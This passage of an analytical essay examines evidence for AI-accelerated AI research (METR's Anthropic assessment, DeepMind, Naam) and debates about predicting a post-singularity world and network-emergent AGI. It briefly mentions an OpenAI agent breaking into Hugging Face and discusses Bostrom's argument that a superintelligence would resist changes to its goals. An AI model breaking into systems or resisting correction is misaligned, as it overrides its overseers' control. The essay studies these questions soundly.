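Eth and Davidson give some evidence that small experiments are useful. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also look for bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But each generation of larger computers has let people discover new algorithms that did not work at smaller scales, and those discoveries would stop if hardware were fixed. Taking all this into account, Eth and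 Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. That range is so wide that I don't think we can tell from the historical data whether a software explosion would happen.

Training time could also slow the loop. The most powerful models take months to train, so a better algorithm may have little effect until the next model is ready. But companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model.

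*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach a finite-time singularity only if the time needed to complete the loop falls rapidly towards zero. If it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential, as in Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay.

### Feedback through chips and factories

Forethought distinguishes two feedback loops besides software. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI helps to produce more chips, which eventually means building more factories, machines and power stations. The software loop can run much faster because a laboratory can try a new algorithm on the chips it already has, while a new chip design has to be manufactured first.

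Historical returns to hardware research look higher than those to software research. Davidson estimated that each doubling of total spending on hardware research halved the cost of computing power about seven times, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought warns that these figures may be too high. They are also hard to compare with the software estimates because they are based on spending instead of the number of researchers.

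The production loop would work through profits. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that can do an office worker's job and costs about $2 an hour to run. If it earned $20 an hour, its owners would want many more chips, and the revenue would pay for them. The price would fall as chips became plentiful, so the first chips would be the most profitable. This loop is the most exposed to the bottlenecks Thorstad describes, because it depends on physical processes, such as concrete setting, that AI cannot speed up much.

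### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until 2026, most of the evidence on AI improving AI came from forecasting models, public benchmarks and companies' accounts of their own work. In August of that year, Anthropic let the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine its internal data. METR worked there until the end of October, interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models.

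METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Some specialists had expected less; according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

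METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. By this estimate, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because making individuals more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Thorstad's bottleneck argument, if coding takes up half the work on each experiment, making it instant can at most double the number of experiments. METR had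 criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed the questions (METR, 2026).

The assessment's biggest weakness is that outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

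The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Salvaggio's point about training on such tasks applies here, since scores could rise faster than the ability to do research. METR itself warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

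METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. But companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Separating the effect of AI from that of extra computing power, as Tadepalli does, is the right approach for judging whether software could improve explosively on a fixed number of chips. There is less reason to separate them when predicting how fast Anthropic will move next year, because Anthropic can buy more chips.

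In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that gives AI agents no special role. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

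This is a serious objection. METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, though it thinks AI's contribution has grown since. The public data cover too few models to settle the matter. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well.

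### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A few days before METR published its assessment, the company told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold, according to *Iron Makes Iron*. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and should not count as a second measurement confirming METR's.

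METR had also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration. A company that sets its own threshold and holds most of the evidence can easily be late to notice that it has crossed it.

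### Google DeepMind and the Epoch Capabilities Index

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI development, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the earlier trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

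Google's leaders have sounded more excited. *2027* quotes Google's cofounder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google to train and release models faster. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

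These remarks are hard to reconcile with the October report if they mean that AI has greatly accelerated the company's progress, but less so if they mean only that AI now does much of the work. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Something may also have changed at DeepMind in the weeks between the report and the interview.

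Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers the whole industry, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A related Epoch AI analysis found faster progress on three measures of capability but no acceleration on a fourth. A change in 2024 is not good evidence that AI agents were speeding up research, for the reason nostalgebraist gives.

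More recently, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that this score was above the earlier trend, which rose by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a few days later. The industry may be starting to accelerate again, but two models released in the same month are not enough evidence to confirm it.

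### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to keep improving very quickly but doubts that this will lead to runaway self-improvement. In September 2026, he estimated that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's report on how its researchers use AI.

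OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of the year, they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. Naam compares this with coding benchmarks, which implied that the best models should complete tasks of about four hours with the same reliability, though he acknowledges that the tasks are different. Still, a research project takes weeks or months, and a system that fails one short task in five will rarely complete a long series of them unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

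Naam also compared OpenAI's increased use of AI with the number of experiments it ran. The company used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. He combined figures like these with evidence of diminishing returns from training and longer thinking, and called the resulting calibration tentative.

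A rough calculation shows how a shortfall of this size could arise. A 124-fold increase in tokens is almost seven doublings, so each doubling went with only about 7% more experiments. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1, compared with 1 if experiments had kept pace with tokens. If r is between 1 and 2, the whole loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and it needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself. This calculation is much simpler than a full model of the loop, but it gives the same shortfall, a factor of 5 to 10.

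In his second article, Naam argues that adding more AI agents would help less than many forecasters assume. Eth and Davidson's toy model, for example, assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In the experiments Naam reviews, larger teams of agents solve many separate problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly as the teams grow, and sometimes stop. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not settle whether he is right, because nobody knows how much worse 1,000 agents would have done than 10,000.

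### Replies to Naam

The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research. If AI helps people choose better experiments, a laboratory could learn much more even if it runs only 1.6 times as many. Some of the extra tokens may also have gone into checking results or writing better code, which would not show up in the count.

OpenAI's researchers had also had little time to adapt. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He suspects the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. People often use a powerful new tool wastefully at first, so an exponent estimated from this period may be too low for later years.

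Another reply is that human researchers were the bottleneck. While they still choose the experiments and read the results, giving each of them a hundred times as much AI cannot produce a hundred times as much research. Full automation would remove that limit. Naam answers that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face diminishing returns. He is right, but the exponent of 0.1 comes from people working with AI, and it could be much higher for AI working alone.

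The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about automated research because he thinks it resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his estimate that an automated researcher working nonstop at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. But with an exponent of 0.1, 50 times as much labour would produce only about 1.5 times as much research, so Patel's argument holds only if the exponent also rises.

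METR's assessment is the most direct challenge to Naam, who wrote before it appeared and saw no sign that progress was accelerating. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has accelerated, mostly because of AI, but this does not show that the loop can sustain itself.

### How the findings fit together

A speed-up can happen whether r is above or below the threshold. If r is 0.7 and AI suddenly doubles the amount of research a company does, the pace of progress doubles at once, then slows as ideas get harder to find, unless something else keeps adding researchers or computing power. Anthropic's acceleration could be the initial jump in such a case.

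DeepMind's steady progress does not prove that r is low, either. If people still do the work that limits the pace, better AI will make little difference until it can do that work too. Progress could then look steady for years and accelerate soon after the last important task is automated, if r is above 1.

METR, DeepMind and Naam could all be roughly right. AI may have made one company's progress perhaps one and a half times as fast, had little measurable effect at another, and still be far from sustaining its own improvement. But the findings count against the idea that AI is already improving itself at a runaway pace without people. METR found that AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers, and an Anthropic chart that Naam reproduces shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

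The next year of data should be more informative. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If AI is making each improvement come faster than the last, the line should bend upwards again without a matching increase in computing power. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident it had found them all.

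## Whether the world after a singularity can be predicted

Whether AI will leave people far behind is a separate question from whether anyone today can know what the world would be like afterwards. Some people believe in a prediction horizon, a limit on what we can know about that world, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, we can know much less about the world after a singularity than people could have known about the results of earlier changes such as the spread of railways. In the strong form, we can know nothing about it, so no forecast is better than any other.

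In 1993 Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had run into "an opaque wall across the future", which he attributed to the gap between human and superhuman minds. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection changes them, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before they try it. A machine that simulated results even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. Vinge also expected superhuman minds to be strange, since they might copy parts of themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He doubted that human ideas of good and evil would fit them, because those ideas assume separate minds that exchange only a little information through speech.

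Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the first weeks or months after a singularity. He also did not keep to the strong claim that the world after it cannot be predicted, since his descriptions of merging minds and very fast networks between them are predictions about that world. He thought people could influence it by choosing how the singularity began, but that, as with starting an avalanche, it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

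### The debate of 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and the argument continued for two weeks on the open Extropians email list. Vinge noticed that audiences had usually doubted that machines could reach the human level, but these commentators mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable.

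Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly about anything. In his view, people can, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, if slowly. Vinge had no "killer argument" against this, but his intuition still favoured the strong form of his claim. He was more confident of a milder one, that superhuman minds would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to think that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. Such a being would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which is fairly easy to imagine.

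Even the comparison with simpler animals does not imply that superhumans would be completely unpredictable. Finney (1998) pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour quite well, although they probably understand nothing. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which also helps it escape people with nets. People might similarly predict a few simple things about superhumans that matter to human survival, without understanding most of what superhumans do.

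Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought Vinge had given too little reason to expect it so soon.

Vinge also preferred "singularity" to "horizon" because of the size of the change. He wrote that the flexible human mind could adapt to past technological horizons, whereas this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. But he agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it more as a horizon, which implies that how much can be known depends partly on the observer.

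### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom's comment, which separated Unpredictability from Verticality and Superintelligence, contains the fullest case against the strong form. He first argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody can tell how present choices would affect it, so there is no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

The strong form could be true despite this unwelcome consequence. Even then, some choices would still matter, because people who liked the present world could try to delay the singularity, although they could not steer towards a good one. In practice, Vinge agreed with Bostrom that thinking ahead is valuable. He wrote that if the takeoff were slow, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death.

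Bostrom's better argument was to make some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several independent, competing agents, which he doubted, he expected some of their behaviour to be predictable from economic reasoning.

The first prediction conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because they have become too strange for us to interact with. If superintelligences reliably spread through space, their absence here needs explaining, but it counts against Bostrom only if other civilisations developed superintelligence early enough and near enough for it to reach us. Vinge thought that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain why we see none better than singularities would.

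### The track hypothesis

Bostrom also thought it might be possible to predict the future in much greater detail, with an argument in four steps:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values.
2. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have its creators' values, and it will not change the most fundamental ones.
3. Its technology will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values.
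4. So the world will probably settle into a state that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each plausible set of values defines a track, and once events are on a track, they follow it to the end. A superintelligence that valued only pleasure would gradually arrange all the matter it could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. One that valued only park benches would make park benches, although Bostrom could not imagine why anyone would build it. A forecaster would list the possible futures by listing the values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence was built.

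On Bostrom's account, the future could still be hard to picture. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or imagine how it would feel.

The second step is the weakest. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes two ways values might pass from people to machines. Designers might be skilled enough to give a machine the goal they intended, or engineers might make a software copy of a human brain that keeps the original's motives. He warns that copying, running or enhancing the brain could easily corrupt its values. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI that only calculates digits of pi than one with human-like values. A serious mistake is therefore much more likely than the wording of the second step suggests. OpenAI's agent presumably did something its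 builders did not want when it broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

A stronger argument is that a superintelligence would keep whatever values it had. One that wants to calculate pi will calculate more digits if it still wants to next year, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its goals. Bostrom gives some exceptions. An agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its promises a basic goal and let others verify the change. An agent might also delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and almost never affects its decisions.

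Small errors could add up. If each generation of AI had a 99% chance of passing its values to the next one intact, the original values would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. Very capable machines would probably do better than 99%, since they would have the motive and the skill to protect their values. The danger would be greatest in the early generations, which would be designed by people or barely superhuman machines.

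It is also unclear whose values matter. Bostrom began with the people who create the superintelligence but later referred to the most influential people of the time. These may be different groups. Thousands of employees, their investors and a government might also all want different things. Some values do not define an end state. Someone who values democracy may want future people to decide for themselves, and a forecaster cannot work out from this what they will decide.

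If the builders' values are not passed on, the rest of the hypothesis could still be true. A single superintelligence with stable goals would still push the world towards a particular end, but forecasters could not use the hypothesis to predict that end from what the builders wanted.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue also shows that people can know something about the result of an agent's actions without knowing what those actions will be. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program can no longer predict its exact moves without a machine's help. But Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

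Vingean uncertainty is the state of mind in which we become less sure of a program's exact actions, but more sure of the final outcome, as the program becomes more intelligent. The article *Vingean uncertainty*, which explains the term, explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds greater than ours.

Yudkowsky had approached the same problem in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by asking what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only choose the best move he can find, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win. Chess ratings quantify this prediction. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% over many games, and a spectator can predict this from the ratings without knowing how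 the pieces move.

People can also predict some of what a machine will do without fully understanding it. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, mentioned the claim that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Passengers can still predict fairly reliably that one will take them to Paris. Yampolskiy cites a more formal example from research on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some are so complicated that nobody can find their exact future without running them step by step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler models could predict their large-scale behaviour.

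The comparison with chess has two limits. First, we know Deep Blue's goal, because its programmers chose it and the rules define winning. If we do not know a superintelligence's goal, we can predict very little from our confidence that it will succeed. Second, even when we know the goal, much else remains uncertain. You can be sure that Deep Blue will win without knowing whether it will sacrifice its queen. Similarly, people could be sure that a superintelligence's plan would work without knowing whether they would survive it.

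### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
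4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof works only if the person must predict every decision. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. The proof also assumes that the person has no help. Someone who had read the machine's plans could predict what it would do next without being clever enough to invent them. A copy of the program could also predict its decisions, but a copy of a superintelligence would be another superintelligence with the same dangers.

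Yampolskiy accepts that his result does not rule out better-than-chance forecasts, and he thinks people may learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical confidence. His argument therefore supports the weak form of the prediction horizon, at least for actions, but not the strong form.

He also draws a bolder conclusion, that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow from the proof. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can make sure that it never plays an illegal one by checking each move against the rules. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. But engineers only need to build one program that they can prove behaves as required. That may still be too difficult, because nobody knows how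 to write "do not harm people" as precisely as the rules of chess.

### Which questions have answers

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that predictability is a matter of degree. A forecaster who can rule out one scenario, or give good reasons for thinking one more likely than another, already knows something. By this standard a single reliable exclusion refutes the strong form. How much more we can know depends on what fixes the answer to each question:

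| Question | What fixes the answer | Confidence today |
|---|---|---|
| Could a probe from Earth reach the Andromeda galaxy within a million years? | Physics | Very high that it could not |
| Would the most common AIs be ones that grow quickly? | Competition | Moderate, if many independent AIs compete |
| Would a superintelligence fill space with happy minds or park benches? | Its goals | Low, unless its goals are known and stable |
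| Which new sciences would it discover? | Nothing now known | None |

The firmest predictions come from physics, especially those about what cannot happen. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe that cannot travel faster than light will need at least 2.5 million years to get there, however intelligent its designer. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 discussion, argued that such limits make useful predictions possible, and that people can discover more of them. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had shown some clear goals to be unattainable, but warned that some barriers we now regard as immovable may be our own misconceptions.

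Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if research never effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology could provide. If this is true, engineers can predict some future capabilities by calculating what is physically possible, long before anyone can build the machines. The conjecture could be false if some possible technologies always remain too difficult to develop. Even if it is true, it does not imply when anyone will gain a capability, whether they will use it, or for what.

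Competition gives a basis for predicting which kinds of agent will become common. If two kinds of AI start out equally numerous, and one grows by 20% a year and the other by 10%, the first will outnumber the second by more than 77 to 1 after fifty years, whatever either of them values. This prediction holds only while both can keep growing and neither can stop the other. A single power that controlled everything could grow as slowly as it liked. Several powers might also agree not to compete. Bostrom's point about changing goals makes this more plausible, since machines that could prove they had adopted a promise as a goal might keep agreements better than people do.

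Bostrom's prediction of expansion into space relies on assumptions about competition and goals as well as physics. He argues that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. But a machine that only wanted to count the grains of sand on one beach would gain little from the resources of other galaxies. If there were many independent powers, only one would need to expand for the prediction to hold. If a hundred of them each had a 5% chance of deciding to expand, and nothing stopped them, the chance that at least one would do so would be more than 99%. If a single superintelligence controlled everything, the prediction would depend entirely on its goals.

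A superintelligence's goals are especially important for predicting what people care about most, such as whether anyone would be happy. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes how expansion could look simple from outside, as a sphere of technology growing evenly in every direction, while any lives inside it depended on how the process began. Distant events can therefore be easier to predict than near ones. He compares this to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, but who will be at her destination after five. The comparison works only if we know the destination, which for a superintelligence means knowing its actual goals, not just its builders' hopes, and having good reason to think those goals will last.

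Present knowledge cannot answer some questions about the world after a singularity, partly because nobody can list the sciences that people have not discovered. Yampolskiy mentions the argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although their brains were much the same. A superintelligence might likewise use facts we do not know, in ways we would not recognise as a strategy until it had worked. We can reduce this ignorance by learning more, but we cannot measure how much of it remains.

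Chaos is a separate limit on prediction, and it would apply even to a superintelligence. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely would extend the forecast by only one bounce. A superintelligence that wanted the ball to land in a particular place would do better to rebuild the machine. To predict where the ball would land then, we would have to know where the superintelligence wanted it to go.

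## A singularity that arises in digital networks

Forecasts based on a superintelligence's goals assume that a particular system has those goals. In the network version of the singularity, the superhuman entity consists of many computers, and perhaps many people, in constant contact. It might be hard to tell what goals such an entity had, or whether it existed.

In 1993, Vinge suggested as one of his routes to the singularity that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities. If networks had spread into everyday objects, it might seem as if everything people had made had woken at the same time. He did not say what would cause the networks to wake up.

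He was more specific about the internet, which he described as a joint tool of people and machines. He thought it was progressing fastest of all the ways to amplify human intelligence on his list. He compared it to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of life on Earth as a data processor, except that the internet ran a million times faster and had millions of intelligent agents, its users. He also wanted people and computers to enter chess tournaments as teams, and office networks to make a group more effective than its members. He thought designers of such networks should treat the group's activity as a "combination organism".

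These examples support a weaker claim than the claim about waking up. A chess player with a computer plays better than the same player alone, but the pair is not a new entity. To show that useful tools could lead to a new entity, Vinge needed to explain how separate things become one.

### Metasystem transitions and the global brain

Turchin had already offered one in his theory of the metasystem transition, in which separate units join into a larger whole with its own level of control. A dish full of cells lacks this essential control, so it is not an animal. Each cell in the dish divides whenever it can, whereas an animal's body regulates when its cells divide. Cancer results when that regulation fails.

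Heylighen argues that people and computers are now going through such a transition, and that the result will be a "global brain". His account has roughly five steps:

1. Technology keeps doing more with less, so it takes less time, energy and money to move goods and especially information.
2. People therefore affect, and depend on, many more people than before, including distant strangers.
3. They coordinate through a shared medium, where one person's work prompts the next person's. A reader who notices a gap in a Wikipedia article can fill it without orders from anyone, much as an ant follows and strengthens a trail that other ants have left.
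4. The medium starts to learn. Software strengthens the links that people use most, as a brain strengthens connections between neurons that are often active together.
5. As more of society's sensing, remembering and deciding passes through the network, it becomes a nervous system for society as a whole.

Heylighen also doubts that a single AI could improve itself explosively in isolation, because he thinks intelligence depends on constant interaction with a body, a society and an environment. He therefore sees the network as the likely place for a singularity, rather than just one of several routes to it.

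The first three steps describe changes that have plainly happened. The fourth has happened too, in that search engines and recommendation systems learn from what people click, but companies choose what these systems learn to do, such as keeping people watching. The fifth step, the actual metasystem transition, has the least support. Governments and companies control parts of the internet and often work against each other, and nothing regulates them all as a body regulates its cells. Cheap communication also helps people quarrel as well as cooperate.

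Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, start from a similar picture of society but do not expect it to become one mind. The agents in their network can be people, machines, companies or cities, and they argue that interactions among them shape society much more than the agents' individual characteristics do. They replace Good's explosion with an "intelligence expansion", which could be sudden or gradual. They think it began when our ancestors started making tools about 2.5 million years ago.

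A feedback loop drives the expansion. Agents with better models of their environment can change it more effectively, but the changed environment poses new problems, which require better models. Farming, for example, gave people a more reliable supply of food and let them settle. Once settled, they had to store goods, forecast the weather and trade with strangers, which took new knowledge. The loop can also fail if the environment changes faster than agents can model it, because they then act on bad models and make it even less stable. Veitas and Weinbaum give financial markets as an example. A network could therefore break down before it became very intelligent.

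They hope for a world with many different worldviews, each open to exchange with its rivals. Temporary coalitions, like those that write open-source software, would replace fixed hierarchies such as nation states. This depends on technology producing enough that nobody has to compete for resources. That is a large assumption, because agents that want to keep growing can exhaust any finite supply. The change would be a singularity in the sense of a phase transition, with no identifiable superintelligence emerging from it.

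### How to tell that a network has become one agent

One possible test is whether the network can do things that its members cannot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence in this way. If fᵢ is the result that member i achieves alone, and g is the result that the group achieves, the group is collectively intelligent when

g > the largest fᵢ

so it has to beat its best member, not just its average one. This is a good test of whether a network is useful, but a network could pass it without being an agent. The price of wheat can reflect facts about harvests that no single trader knows, yet the wheat market is not trying to achieve anything.

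The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit also require a group agent to have beliefs and goals of its own, which may differ from those of its members. Suppose three AI agents run a firm whose rule is to buy a machine if it is both reliable and affordable. The first agent thinks a particular machine is both, the second thinks it is reliable but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unreliable. A majority believes the machine is reliable and a majority believes it is affordable, but only the first agent wants to buy it. If the firm votes on each question and then follows its rule, it will buy a machine that two of its three members would reject. The decision follows from the firm's own judgements on the two questions and can't be predicted just by counting how many members want the machine.

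Behaviour over time would be better evidence that a network is one agent than a single decision would. The network would look like one agent if it pursued the same goal after its members had been replaced, found another method when somebody blocked its usual one, and restrained members who worked against the goal. A large company does all of this. A telephone network does not, because it carries calls for other people's purposes and has no goal of its own. The internet sends data around a broken cable, but in doing so it serves a narrow aim that engineers built in, more like a thermostat's than a company's.

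Companies pass these tests, so group agents that can do more than any person have existed for a long time. A network singularity would have to meet a higher standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable one by treating a system as superintelligent if it is more capable than large organisations of people.

### General intelligence from many specialists

The recent version of the idea replaces most of Vinge's human users with AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent takes the job and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures from the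 filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

The main argument for this scenario is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This creates demand for specialized agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. The agents also need common standards for communicating, and some already exist, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. If agents remain expensive to deploy, the network will stay sparse. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than its safety measures.

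General ability could then appear suddenly without anyone training a better model. The necessary skills might already be scattered across the network, and a new program that was better at dividing up work could bring them together. People might even be part of the patchwork, working for the agents instead of using the network as Vinge had imagined. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

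No laboratory would have built an AGI that emerged from a network of agents as a product, so there might be no obvious moment to test it. Proposed ways to detect it include tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents form with unusually heavy traffic between them. Such clusters would be the closest thing to evidence of a single agent, but they would be ambiguous. For example, a payment service might have heavy traffic with every other agent because they all have to pay.

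Better individual models weaken the case for a patchwork. The paper notes that most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours, but the best ones can now do much longer tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, and found that coordination brought diminishing returns once a single agent was good enough. Teams without a central check on their work also tended to spread errors. A patchwork may therefore matter most for jobs that are too large, rather than too varied, for one agent.

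Genewein and colleagues consider whether groups of AIs that are already generally intelligent could become superintelligent together. Digital agents can exchange far more information than people can, so an AI chief executive could talk to every employee without layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues also illustrate the value of specialization by pointing out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Among AIs, specialization could also create a feedback loop. Specialists use fewer resources, the resources saved can support more agents, and a larger population has room for new specialities.

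They admit that present groups of agents gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, because the "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters when agents answer the same question and pool their answers. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), then N agents are worth only

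N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones:

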